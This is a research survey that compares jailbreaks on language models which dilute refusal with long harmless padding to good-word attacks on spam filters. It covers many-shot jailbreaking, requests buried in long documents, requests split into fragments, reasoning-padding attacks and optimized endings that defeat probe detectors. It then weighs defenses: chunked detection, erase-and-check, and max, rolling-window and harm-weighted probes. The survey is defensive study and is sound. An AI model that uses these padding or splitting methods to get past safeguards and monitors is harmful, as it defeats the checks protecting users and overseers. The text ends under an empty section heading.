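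They traced the drop to a small set of attention heads that suppress refusal. Switching these heads off made the models refuse more and brought the attack success rate below 10%. Zhao and colleagues had earlier found heads that support refusal, and switching those heads off weakened the refusal signal.

Both accounts could be right, since they describe different experiments. Yin and colleagues tracked the signal within a single stretch of reasoning, mostly without long harmless padding, while Zhao and colleagues compared reasoning of different lengths. But the two accounts imply different fixes. Drawing attention back to the harmful words should help if the model attends too little to them, but it may do little if the model detects the harm throughout and the signal disappears just before the answer.

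### Many-shot jailbreaking and harmless filler

Researchers knew before 2025 that long prompts could undermine refusal. In 2024, Anil and colleagues described many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, and here it learns to answer harmful questions. Unlike dilution, this method adds harmful text, which works by setting a pattern for the model to continue.

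Many-shot jailbreaking still has some effect on small open models. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) found that increasing the number of harmful examples from 32 to 256 raised the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 22.0% to 39.5%. Adding one example of safe behavior right before the model's answer counteracted much of their influence.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested whether the examples in a many-shot attack have to be harmful. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, ordinary prose or meaningless filler. Harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and often better on Llama models.

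Their comparison of two versions of Llama-3.1-8B suggests why. Before instruction and safety training, the model was vulnerable to harmful examples and resisted harmless ones, as expected if it was copying a pattern. Training made it less vulnerable to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. It seems to have reduced the copying without protecting the model from long text in general.

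But most of these tests also included an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. As prompts grew longer, the success rate typically peaked early, fell, and rose again near the limit, whereas simple dilution would predict a steady rise.

### Requests inside long harmless documents

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of padding because it added harmless text without using feedback to rewrite the request. As the text grew, the attack success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, and only from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Mistral-7B refused less often with longer text, but its attack success rate fell slightly, from 58% to 54.5%, apparently because it also became worse at carrying out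 the requests.

On Llama-3.1-8B, irrelevant padding had much less effect than padding on a topic related to the request. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model pays more attention to related text, which leaves less for the harmful words. This would fit the falling attention ratio in Qwen3-14B, although they did not measure attention themselves. It is harder to reconcile with the success of meaningless filler in Kim and colleagues' tests, unless those attacks succeeded largely because of the instruction to misbehave. The attack was less effective when the request came at the end of the prompt, close to where the model starts its answer.

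Larger and newer models do much better when the padding is unrelated. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on harmful requests placed at random points in text from books. Some prompts stated the request outright, and others split it into fragments that the model had to piece together. The table shows the share of responses that did not fulfill the harmful request. The fragment columns average the results from three ways of splitting the request.

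| Model | Stated outright, no padding | Stated outright, 64,000 tokens | In fragments, no padding | In fragments, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Average of all 15 models | 100% | 95% | 55% | 42% |

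When the request was explicit, padding made little difference to most models. Gemini 3 Flash was the big exception, and without it the average at 64,000 tokens would be 97%. Splitting up the request did more damage on average than padding, and combining the two was especially bad for some models. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 91% to 40% as the padding grew, while Qwen3-Next-80B became safer.

GPT-OSS-20B could almost perfectly piece together harmless requests split up the same way, even at 64,000 tokens, so the failures do not seem to come from difficulty finding the fragments.

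More reasoning helped here. With fragments in 64,000 tokens of text, GPT-OSS-120B's share of safe responses rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. Reasoning traces from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B suggest that at low effort the model usually assembled the request without recognizing it as harmful. The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. In these tests the model had to work out what was being requested, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' attack much of the reasoning was about a puzzle.

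Even the newest models in this comparison now have successors, and the results differ too much between models to assume that the successors behave the same way.

### When long text makes models refuse more

Long text can also raise the refusal rate. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, by adding up to 200,000 random tokens to harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed very high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to about half its starting level according to the results section.

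These figures are weaker evidence about safety than they seem, because the same padding also hurt performance on harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on those tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. A model that can no longer follow its task may refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, or may fail to refuse but still be unable to do anything dangerous. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the additional refusals.

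*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found a similar rise with harmless questions that rested on a false premise. Claude Haiku declined none of them at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000, and Claude Sonnet 5 declined 78.8% at 512,000. Studies of refusal in long text therefore need to include harmless requests of the same length, or researchers may mistake a model's confusion for caution.

### Safety instructions in long text

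Padding can also weaken safety instructions. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested several defenses against known jailbreaks while adding increasing amounts of harmless text. One defense was a safety instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The safety instruction was competitive with the other defenses when the text was short, but it became less effective as the text grew. Eventually, the model did worse with the instruction than without it, given the same padding.

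Defenses that adjusted the model's activations at every token, including one that strengthened a refusal direction, kept working at all lengths tested. This would be expected if a safety signal from a fixed passage loses influence as other text accumulates, because an adjustment at every token doesn't depend on the model still attending to that passage.

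## Is it the same effect as in spam filters?

Padding a spam message with benign text gets it delivered by lowering its total score. Refusal dilution looks similar, but the arithmetic may be different. Whether the effect is the same depends on pooling, the rule that combines the scores of many words or tokens into one score for the whole text.

### Four pooling rules on one example

Suppose a harmful request is 20 tokens long, and a detector gives each of these tokens a harm score of 8 and each padding token a score of 0. The detector flags any text whose pooled score is above 1. These numbers are only illustrative. The table shows the pooled score under four pooling rules as the padding grows.

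| Padding tokens | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Attention-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 140 | 160 | 1 | 8 | 5.9 |
| 400 | 160 | 0.38 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 47,000 | 160 | 0.003 | 8 | 0.07 |

The sum, which naive Bayes uses, stays at 160 however long the text gets, and the maximum stays at 8. The mean falls to the threshold of 1 at 140 padding tokens, because the sum of 160 is then spread over 160 tokens.

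The last column is also an average, but it weights tokens by attention, using the formula for attention heads given earlier (known as softmax). A token's attention score is separate from its harm score. If every payload token's attention score is higher than every padding token's by Δ, then k payload tokens among m padding tokens receive this share of the attention:

$$\text{share} = \frac{k\,e^{\Delta}}{k\,e^{\Delta} + m}$$

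The table uses an advantage of Δ = 3, which makes one payload token count as much as about 20 padding tokens. The payload gets about half of the attention at 400 padding tokens and 0.85% at 47,000, the longest reasoning for which Zhao and colleagues measured the refusal signal. The pooled score reaches the threshold at about 2,800 padding tokens, 20 times as many as for the plain mean, so attention with a fixed advantage delays dilution but does not prevent it.

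Padding lowers a sum only if its weights are negative, which is why random dictionary words backfired against Lowd and Meek's filters and spammers had to look for good words. Padding lowers an average whenever it scores below the payload, even if it looks slightly harmful itself. If each padding token scored 0.5 instead of 0, 280 of them would raise the sum from 160 to 300 but still bring the mean down to 1. An attacker can therefore lower an average with enough neutral text, without knowing which words have negative weights.

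But an average can't fall below the padding's score. If each padding token scored 2, the average would approach 2 and the detector would flag the text however long it was.

### Averages in real detectors

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested a harm detector for Falcon-Mamba-7B, a small open model. The detector used a mean over the whole prompt. When they appended harmless sentences to harmful requests, it caught 81% of the requests with four added sentences, 30% with six and 6% with eight.

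Padding had lowered the harmful requests' harm score from 7.86 to −3.8, still well above the score of around −24 for ordinary harmless prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan then lowered the threshold to −18, which wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. The detector then caught every harmful request they tested, even with 256 added sentences, because the mean had leveled off near the filler's score. They acknowledge that filler with a much lower score could still defeat it.

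Kramár and colleagues compared pooling rules on much longer text. They placed harmful cybersecurity requests among large amounts of code, and used a similar method to build harmless prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. The maximum probe in the table takes the highest value that any token reaches on each of several learned scores, then adds those values.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
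|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, trained on short text | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, training included long text | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |

The mean and the maximum behaved much as in the illustrative example. The maximum also flagged more harmless prompts, presumably because a longer text contains more tokens that could score high by chance. The two attention probes used the same kind of pooling, but one missed 88% of long attacks and the other missed about 1%. Because attention weights are learned, suitable training can keep them focused on a small payload in a very long text.

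### How far refusal behaves like an average

Engineers chose the pooling rules for these detectors. Refusal developed during training without anyone choosing such a rule, so experiments are needed to determine whether it works like an average.

Zhao and colleagues found that as the reasoning got longer, the refusal signal fell for harmful requests but hardly changed for harmless ones that followed the same puzzle. Averaging would produce this pattern if the puzzle text scored about the same as a harmless request, but so would any other process that gradually made the model less sensitive to the request.

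There is also a mathematical reason to expect some dilution. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that in a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the attention on any single token must approach zero as the text grows without limit. This happens because the attention is split among more and more tokens, while any one token's advantage over the others is limited.

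How quickly this happens depends on the size of the advantage. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, derived the advantage needed to keep a given share of the attention on the important tokens. For half of the attention, it is

$$\Delta \ge \ln\frac{m}{k}$$

A 20-token payload therefore needs an advantage of 3.0 among 400 padding tokens and 7.8 among 47,000. Each doubling of the padding raises the required advantage by only 0.7.

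Real models may well have advantages this large. Veličković and colleagues gave two of Google's Gemma models about 4,000 tokens of code and measured the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores in each head. The gap averaged 5.7 in the smaller model, with a maximum of 14.8, and 5.8 in the larger one, with a maximum of 32.7. In the illustrative example with 47,000 padding tokens, the payload would keep 11% of the attention with an advantage of 5.7 and 90% with an advantage of 10.

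These gaps compare the two most extreme tokens, so a payload's typical advantage is probably smaller. But refusal might depend on a few unusually focused heads. So the formula can predict almost complete dilution or almost none, depending on a number that the Gemma measurements don't provide for harmful requests.

The formula also describes only one head in one layer, and it assumes that attention scores stay the same as the text grows. The attention ratio that Zhao and colleagues measured fell, so the longer text must have changed those scores.

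A model with many layers can also detect the harm early and pass the result on. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found the strongest refusal signal immediately after the harmful words, for instance at the question mark that followed. The signal then weakened and partly recovered at the last position. In models that process text from left to right, padding after the request cannot change what the model has already computed at the request, only make it harder for later tokens to use.

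A language model doesn't need attention to refuse. Falcon-Mamba has no attention and carries information forward in a running state. Bosco and Srinivasan took a refusal direction from a Llama model, translated it into Falcon-Mamba's activations and removed it there. The attack success rate rose from 10.5% to 44%. When they removed a random direction instead, the rate was 9%. Padding might weaken refusal in such a model too, but the softmax formula would not explain how.

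The behavior of whole models is even harder to reconcile with a simple average. If padding has a constant average score, adding more should move the refusal signal in only one direction. In the tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose at first but fell between 200,000 and 800,000 random tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate dipped slightly and then jumped near the model's maximum context length. Most of the models Fu and colleagues tested still refused nearly all explicit requests placed in 64,000 tokens of unrelated text.

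Averaging therefore plausibly explains part of the effect in models such as Qwen3-14B, where the refusal signal fell steadily. The evidence doesn't support it as a general rule for how language models refuse.

### A human recipient and a model that does the work

A spammer needs the filter to misjudge the message and a person to understand it. The person can skip the padding, or won't see it if the spammer has hidden it. Extra padding therefore does little to stop the person understanding the message, as long as the offer remains visible.

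An attacker wants the language model itself to answer the request, so the model has to find the payload in the padding, understand it and produce something useful. Padding that confuses the model can ruin the attack even if it prevents a refusal. For example, the random tokens that halved GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks also cut its score on harmful ones to about a third.

The attacker therefore needs enough padding to weaken refusal but not so much that the answer becomes useless. For some models, no such amount may exist. The position of the request may create a similar conflict. Shah and colleagues' attack worked less well with the request at the end of the prompt, but the agents that Hadeliya and colleagues tested performed worse when padding came between the task and the answer. The two studies used different models, so the conflict may not occur in every model.

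Better models could make dilution easier or harder for attackers. A model that reliably finds a short request in a long document can carry out a buried harmful one, but it may also be better at recognizing the harm. The fragment tests by Fu and colleagues suggest that being able to find the request does not guarantee being able to recognize the harm.

### When the judge also carries out the request

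An email filter is separate from the person who reads the email, so a spammer can fool the filter with a message the reader still understands. When a language model relies on its own refusal, the same model judges the request and carries it out. An attacker can't hide the request completely, because the model has to understand it to answer it.

This helps the defender less than it might seem to, because understanding a request and refusing it are partly separate processes. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) cites a finding by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, a different team from the one that proposed refusal dilution. They found that models represent harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at later positions. An attack could therefore disrupt only the step from recognizing harm to refusing, or it could weaken the recognition itself.

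Refusal rates don't distinguish the two failures, which need different fixes. If the model still detects the harm, developers need to make better use of that signal. If it doesn't, they need more or better safety training data.

Combining the two roles also makes feedback easier to get. A spammer needs an account behind the filter to see whether a message got through, whereas a chatbot user can see from each reply whether the model refused, and a partial answer may reveal more than a yes or no would.

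A mail filter also differs in timing because it normally decides before the recipient sees the message, whereas an agent can start a task and refuse partway through. Hadeliya and colleagues found a small share of these delayed refusals and warned that the agent might have gathered information or used its tools before refusing.

A separate safeguard classifier makes the situation more like email, because one system judges the request and another answers it. The attacker can then look for text that the classifier misjudges but the main model interprets correctly. The risk is greater if the classifier is much weaker than the main model or reads only part of the text. But if the model's own refusal still works, the attacker has to get past both the classifier and the refusal, and also get a useful answer.

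### Padding that the model writes itself

A spammer has to supply every word of padding, but someone attacking a reasoning model can supply a puzzle and have the model write most of the harmless text as it reasons. In the attack by Zhao and colleagues, this reasoning often lasted more than five minutes. Because the prompt can be much shorter than the text surrounding the request, a limit on prompt length or a classifier that reads only the prompt would miss most of the padding.

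The attacker also gives up control over what the padding contains. The model's reasoning might be about the puzzle, or it might identify the request as harmful and explain why to refuse it. In the second case, the extra text supports refusal instead of diluting it.

*Beyond a Single Direction* measured this effect in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open reasoning model. Altering the model's activations turned refusals into compliance in 39% of cases when the researchers kept the original reasoning, and in 70% when they removed it. The written reasoning helped maintain the refusal, much as a strongly spammy word in the padding would raise a spam filter's score.

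An attacker relying on the model's own reasoning therefore has to keep the model reasoning about harmless material, which is harder than copying a harmless paragraph into an email. Unlike a mail provider, the developer can also monitor the reasoning as the model writes it and limit its length.

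## Does judging each part separately stop dilution?

Padding works because a filter classifies the payload and the padding together, as one text. One remedy is to judge the parts of a text separately and block the whole text if any part is bad. Jorgensen and colleagues tried this on spam in 2008, and several teams have since tried it on the classifiers that guard language models. It stops much of the simplest padding, but it can cause more false alarms on long harmless texts and can miss harm that is apparent only when the parts are read together.

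### When one bad part is enough

Jorgensen and colleagues used multiple instance learning, which came from drug research. A drug molecule can take several shapes, and it binds to a protein if at least one of them fits. A lab test shows whether the molecule binds, but not which shape was responsible. Similarly, an email label applies to the whole message and doesn't show which part made it spam.

The method treats a message B as a collection of n parts, X_1 to X_n, and counts the message as legitimate only if every part is legitimate:

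$$P(\text{legit}\mid B)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(\text{legit}\mid X_j), \qquad P(\text{spam}\mid B)=1-\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(\text{legit}\mid X_j)$$

Each part's probability comes from logistic regression. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities for whole messages fit the labels, so nobody has to mark the spam within a message.

Suppose one part of a message offers cheap pills and is 97% likely to be spam, and a second part full of good words is 1% likely to be spam. The probability that the message is legitimate is 0.03 × 0.99, or just under 3%, so the filter still rates it 97% likely to be spam. Each added part multiplies that probability of legitimacy by at most 1, so it can never make the message look more legitimate. In naive Bayes, by contrast, one more word like "Monday" was enough to get the pill advertisement delivered.

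This protection depends on the padding and the payload landing in different parts.

### Four ways to split an email

Jorgensen and colleagues tested four ways of making the parts:

- Halves: the top and bottom of the message.
- Word type: one group each for spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking words, wherever they appear in the message.
- Projection: one part for the message's overlap with typical spam, and one for its overlap with typical legitimate mail.
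- Subtraction: one part for how the message differs from the average spam message, and one for how it differs from the average legitimate message.

They divided 36,674 messages from a public collection into 11 batches by date, trained the filters on each batch and tested them on the next. For the attack, they listed the 1,000 words most characteristic of legitimate mail and added up to 500 of them to half of the spam in each test batch. Only about 10% of the added words were among the 500 features the filters used, so the attack was much weaker than the number of added words suggests. They set the thresholds so that 90% of flagged messages were spam.

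In a harsher test, they assumed the attacker knew the training mail and the chosen features, and they added all of the filter's good words to every spam message. The table shows recall in both tests.

| Filter | No padding | 500 good words | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, unsplit | 98.6% | 56.7% | 5.7% |
| Naive Bayes, unsplit | 98.4% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
| Support vector machine, unsplit | 98.4% | 53.1% | 3.4% |
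| Split into halves | 97.2% | 67.3% | 41.6% |
| Split by word type | 96.3% | 92.7% | 74.3% |
| Split by projection | 93.8% | 60.7% | 46.6% |
| Split by subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% | 34.8% |

The middle column understates the damage because half of the spam had no padding. If logistic regression still caught the unpadded half as well as before, it caught only about 15% of the padded half. By the same calculation, splitting into halves caught about 37% of the padded spam, and splitting by word type caught 89%.

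How messages were split mattered more than the learning method. Multiple instance learning that treated the whole message as one part behaved almost exactly like ordinary logistic regression, and splitting by subtraction was no better.

Splitting each message into halves worked until the padding reached about 50 words. A longer block at the end of a short message extends into both halves, and good words can then outweigh the spam in each. Spammers could also scatter good words among the spam's own words. When Jorgensen and colleagues tried this, recall with halves fell to 50.6%. Logistic regression on the whole message ignores word order, so its recall with 500 good words would have stayed at about 56.7%, which made splitting at a predictable place worse than not splitting.

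Splitting by word type avoids this problem because good words go into their own group wherever the spammer puts them. A simpler filter could discard the neutral and legitimate-looking words and classify each message using only the spam-like ones. Jorgensen and colleagues found that adding good words did not affect such filters, but their recall never exceeded 75.7% (72.3% for plain logistic regression). The discarded words had helped identify roughly a quarter of the spam.

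Those figures may also explain the result against an attacker with full knowledge. Splitting by word type still caught 74.3% of spam, close to what spam-like words can achieve alone, so the other groups were probably no longer helping. Even this filter had become unreliable, since 23% of the messages it flagged were legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues considered every version defeated for practical purposes, though they thought it unrealistic for an attacker to know so much.

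### Cutting long prompts into pieces

A language model interprets words in order, so sorting them into groups would destroy much of the meaning. Safeguard classifiers therefore usually split text by position.

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested 15 configurations of open classifiers on short harmful and harmless samples placed in Wikipedia text, with inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. Recall on harmful samples fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. When they filled the space with copies of the harmful sample instead, recall fell by only 18 points. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution rather than length itself.

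In a further test on six of the classifiers, hiding everything except the harmful sample raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. Keeping only an equal amount of random padding lowered recall to 24.0%. Shortening the text therefore helps only if the harmful part remains, and its location isn't known in advance.

Chen and colleagues' solution, chunked detection, cuts the input into segments of 64 to 512 words, runs the classifier on each, and flags the input if any segment looks harmful. They used part of their test collection to choose the segment size for each classifier and input length, with no splitting as one of the options.

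They scored the results with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Without splitting, the average F1 score fell from 82.7 on the shortest inputs to 40.2 on the longest. With splitting, it fell only from 85.0 to 79.4. Splitting also raised recall on Shah and colleagues' haystack attack from 65% to 81%. Two classifiers that already handled long text fairly well gained almost nothing on average across five tests.

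*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested less padding. The researchers placed each of 94 hateful passages among three harmless news texts of 250 to 350 words and asked models to translate the result. A classifier screened the input either whole or in pieces of up to 300 words. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 produced a harmful translation. Llama Guard is a family of open classifiers from Meta, and the Moderation API is OpenAI's.

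| Classifier | Passage alone | Padded, checked whole | Padded, checked in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 89.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 95.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 75.5% | 3.2% |
| Moderation API | 0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

Splitting the texts helped every classifier, but the choice of classifier mattered just as much. The Moderation API did nearly as well on whole texts as Llama Guard 3 did on pieces. These figures cover only harmful passages, so they don't show how many harmless texts the extra checks would block.

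Some of the remaining failures may be due to where the text is cut. A fixed cut can split a harmful passage between two segments or leave it in a segment that is mostly news. Overlapping the segments prevents splits in short enough passages. If each segment is W words long and a new one starts every S words, any passage of up to W − S + 1 words will fall entirely within some segment. Segments of 300 words that start every 150 words would keep any passage of up to 151 words intact, but would require about twice as many checks as segments that don't overlap.

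An earlier defense, erase-and-check (2023), avoids choosing where to split the prompt. It deletes tokens from the prompt, runs a safety classifier on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the classifier flags any version as harmful. If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a request, deleting one token at a time from the end recovers the original request within d steps. The defense therefore catches the padded prompt whenever the classifier would catch the request alone.

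Chunked detection offers no such guarantee. But the guarantee can take d extra checks, and far more if the padding could be anywhere in the prompt. This was feasible for attacks that appended a couple of dozen tokens. With 47,000 tokens of padding, it would require up to 47,000 extra checks.

Chen and colleagues also tried a remedy that leaves the text whole. In each classifier, they found the attention heads that attended most reliably to harmful passages and divided those heads' attention scores by a number τ below 1. This multiplies the payload's advantage Δ by 1/τ. In the earlier example with 47,000 padding tokens, τ = 0.5 would raise the advantage from 3 to 6 and the payload's share of attention from 0.85% to about 15%. Across five tests, this sharpening improved the classifiers' scores by 13 points on average, compared with 22 for splitting, and added almost no computation. It might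 be worth trying on a chat model's own refusal, which splitting cannot repair because the model still has to read the whole prompt to answer.

### Why scoring every token is not enough

Some safeguard classifiers already classify every token. The streaming version in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels each token of an answer as safe, unsafe or controversial while the main model is still generating it. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes the usual way to score such systems, which counts a text as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any point.

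*SentGuard* (2026) checks the text after each sentence instead of after each token, because checking every token requires many more verdicts and often means judging half-finished statements. The classifier checks the text so far while the main model writes the next sentence, and the user sees only sentences that have passed.

Flagging a text if any token triggers does not rule out dilution, because harmless text before the payload can lower the payload's scores before they are pooled. This rule amounts to taking the maximum score, which padding could not lower if each token were scored independently. But *PGuard* (2026) explains that every score in its own streaming classifier draws on all of the text up to that point.

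Chen and colleagues found that the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, in its strict mode, caught 84.6% of harmful samples in the shortest texts and 18.4% in the longest, a larger drop than for the version that gives one verdict on the whole text. Chunked detection avoids this problem by running the classifier afresh on each segment, so text elsewhere cannot affect the result.

### Maximum and rolling-window probes

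Judging each part in isolation takes more computation with activation probes, because they reuse activations that the main model computed while processing all the text. The Gemini probes nevertheless performed well on long text after Kramár and colleagues changed the pooling rule.

Their maximum probe adds up the highest value of each of its H token scores:

$$f(S)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\; v_h^{\top}y_j$$

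Here y_j is the processed list of activations at token j, and v_h is the list of learned weights for score h. Low-scoring tokens cannot lower this total, but one unusual token can raise it.

The rolling-window probe is a compromise. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, introduced a version that averages the scores in every short stretch of text and keeps the highest average. Kramár and colleagues added attention weights α_j. For each of its scores, their probe computes an average for every window of w = 10 tokens and keeps the highest one:

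$$\bar v_t=\frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}\alpha_j}, \qquad \text{pooled score}=\max_t \bar v_t$$

Here v_j is token j's score. The denominator includes only the tokens in the window, so padding outside the window doesn't reduce the payload's weight.

This probe was trained only on short text, yet it missed just 3.0% of the attacks hidden in long code and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. The attention probe trained on long text did slightly better, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short text. A better pooling rule therefore gave most of the benefit of training on long text.

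Cunningham and colleagues also average over a sliding window when they train their probes, so that one token with an unusually high score does not mark an entire exchange as harmful.

### Weighting tokens by their own harm score

Bosco and Srinivasan proposed another way to keep padding from dominating an average, which they call a harm-weighted pool. If token t has harm score s_t, the pooled score is

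$$s_{\text{pool}}=\sum_t \frac{e^{\tau s_t}}{\sum_u e^{\tau s_u}}\,s_t$$

The fraction is a softmax again, but each token's weight now depends on its harm score. At τ = 0, every token has equal weight, so the result is the mean. As τ grows, the result approaches the maximum. McKenzie and colleagues had tested the same kind of pooling a year earlier.

The rule is strictly immune to dilution only in the limit, although Bosco and Srinivasan describe it as immune by construction. In the earlier example, 20 payload tokens score 8 and the padding scores 0. With τ = 1, each payload token has about 3,000 times the weight of a padding token. The pooled score would be 4.5 with 47,000 padding tokens and would fall to the threshold of 1 at about 417,000. With τ = 2, the score would still be almost exactly 8 with 47,000 padding tokens. Dilution is negligible when the gap in harm scores or τ is large,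 which seems to have been the case in their tests.

On Falcon-Mamba, the pooled score of padded harmful requests stayed at 57 through 256 added sentences, far above the threshold of 6. Bosco and Srinivasan then used a search program to look for a short ending that would lower the detector's score. The ending it found cut the original mean detector's detection rate from 100% to zero and raised the attack success rate from 6.7% to 95%. The harm-weighted pool still detected all of the same prompts, and its median score fell only from 46.0 to 45.7. A second search aimed at the harm-weighted pool itself also failed.

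These tests added text only after the request, which is the easiest case for the defender because later text can't change the request's activations. Text placed before the request could change them, and if it removed the harm signal from every token, no pooling rule could recover it. Bosco and Srinivasan also don't cover attackers who rewrite the request.

The results also don't show that this particular rule is necessary. A plain maximum caught every prompt with the optimized ending, and so did the original mean with the lower threshold described earlier.

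### How false alarms add up

Every additional part gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless texts with at least one flagged segment is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

for texts of n segments. The table uses a false positive rate of 0.1% per segment. The last column shows how low that rate would have to be to keep the total for whole texts at 0.1%.

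| Segments | Harmless texts flagged | Rate per segment needed for a 0.1% total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.0001% |

At 100 segments, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless segment in a thousand would block almost one harmless text in ten. Smaller segments leave less room for padding around a payload but create more chances for a false positive. A text of 32,768 words contains 512 segments of 64 words or 64 segments of 512 words, and at 0.1% per segment the formula gives false positive rates of 40% and 6%, respectively. Raising the threshold would lower these rates but also reduce recall.

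Real errors are correlated. If a classifier misclassifies one page of a cybersecurity textbook, it will probably misclassify others too, so the errors are concentrated in fewer texts. With 100 segments per text and an error rate of 0.1% per segment, the share of texts with at least one error could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all the errors fall in the same texts, to 10%, if no text has more than one. Independent errors would give about 9.5%, which is close to the maximum.

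One version of Gemini's maximum probe flagged 1.1% of harmless short prompts and 82% of harmless long ones, while the rolling-window probe flagged 0.7% and 1.2%. A detector that takes a maximum can therefore have a low false positive rate on long texts, but developers can't learn that rate by testing short ones.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues' first classifier screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a more accurate one, which makes the decision. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide the roughly 8% of cases where their probe was least certain. The combination had a lower error rate than either one alone, though the margins of error were wide.

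In the example with 100 segments, a second classifier that cleared 99 of every 100 false alarms would cut the false alarm rate for whole texts from 9.5% to about 0.1%. It would probably have to focus on the flagged segment and its surroundings, because the padding could dilute its verdict too if it judged the whole text.

### Harm that no single part shows

The formula for multiple instance learning assumes that a bad text has at least one bad part, which isn't true of some harmful requests. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, models had to assemble a request from fragments scattered through a long text. A classifier that judged each fragment alone might find nothing wrong with any of them.

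Attackers have used this approach against deployed safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues' testers split a harmful request across harmless-looking pieces of a larger text, and sometimes also had the model disguise its answer. This let them evade an earlier system that checked the user's input and the model's answer separately.

Such attacks give the attacker less accurate answers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, fell from 74% to 49% when the researchers applied one attack to the questions, and to 32% with another. The difference suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

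Cunningham and colleagues responded by checking the answer in batches as the model writes it, together with the conversation so far. The pieces often come together in the answer, where the harm is easier to recognize. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against this system, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the old one. The new rate is about half the old one, but two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

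Harm can also build up over several turns of a conversation. Kramár and colleagues tested conversations that began innocently and gradually became malicious. Their rolling-window probe missed 26% of these, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the conversation as text, missed 14%. Both missed 8.6% of short attacks. Some of Gemini's advantage on gradual attacks came from flagging more readily, since it flagged 20% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 11% for the probe.

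McKenzie and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained probes to recognize conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Pooling rules that used every token worked best overall, while the maximum and the rolling window did relatively well only on one set of medical dialogues. The researchers suggest that particular words were enough to classify those dialogues, whereas most of the other conversations had to be read as a whole.

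Missing context can also cause false alarms. A classifier that reads only one paragraph of a news report may mistake a threat quoted there for a real one.

Developers can check both the whole text and each segment, and block the text if either check fires. An attacker would then need enough padding to defeat the whole-text check and a payload that gets past the check on its own segment. However, the false alarms from the two checks would add up, and neither check would help against someone who asks about each piece in a separate conversation and combines the answers.

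## Can a defense rest on features that padding cannot change?

Splitting a text protects the verdict only if the padding and the payload end up in different parts. The alternative is to judge the whole text by features that padding barely affects. Spam and malware researchers pursued this idea for more than a decade. Some made each good word count for less, and others built classifiers in which good words don't count.

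### Spreading the weight over many words

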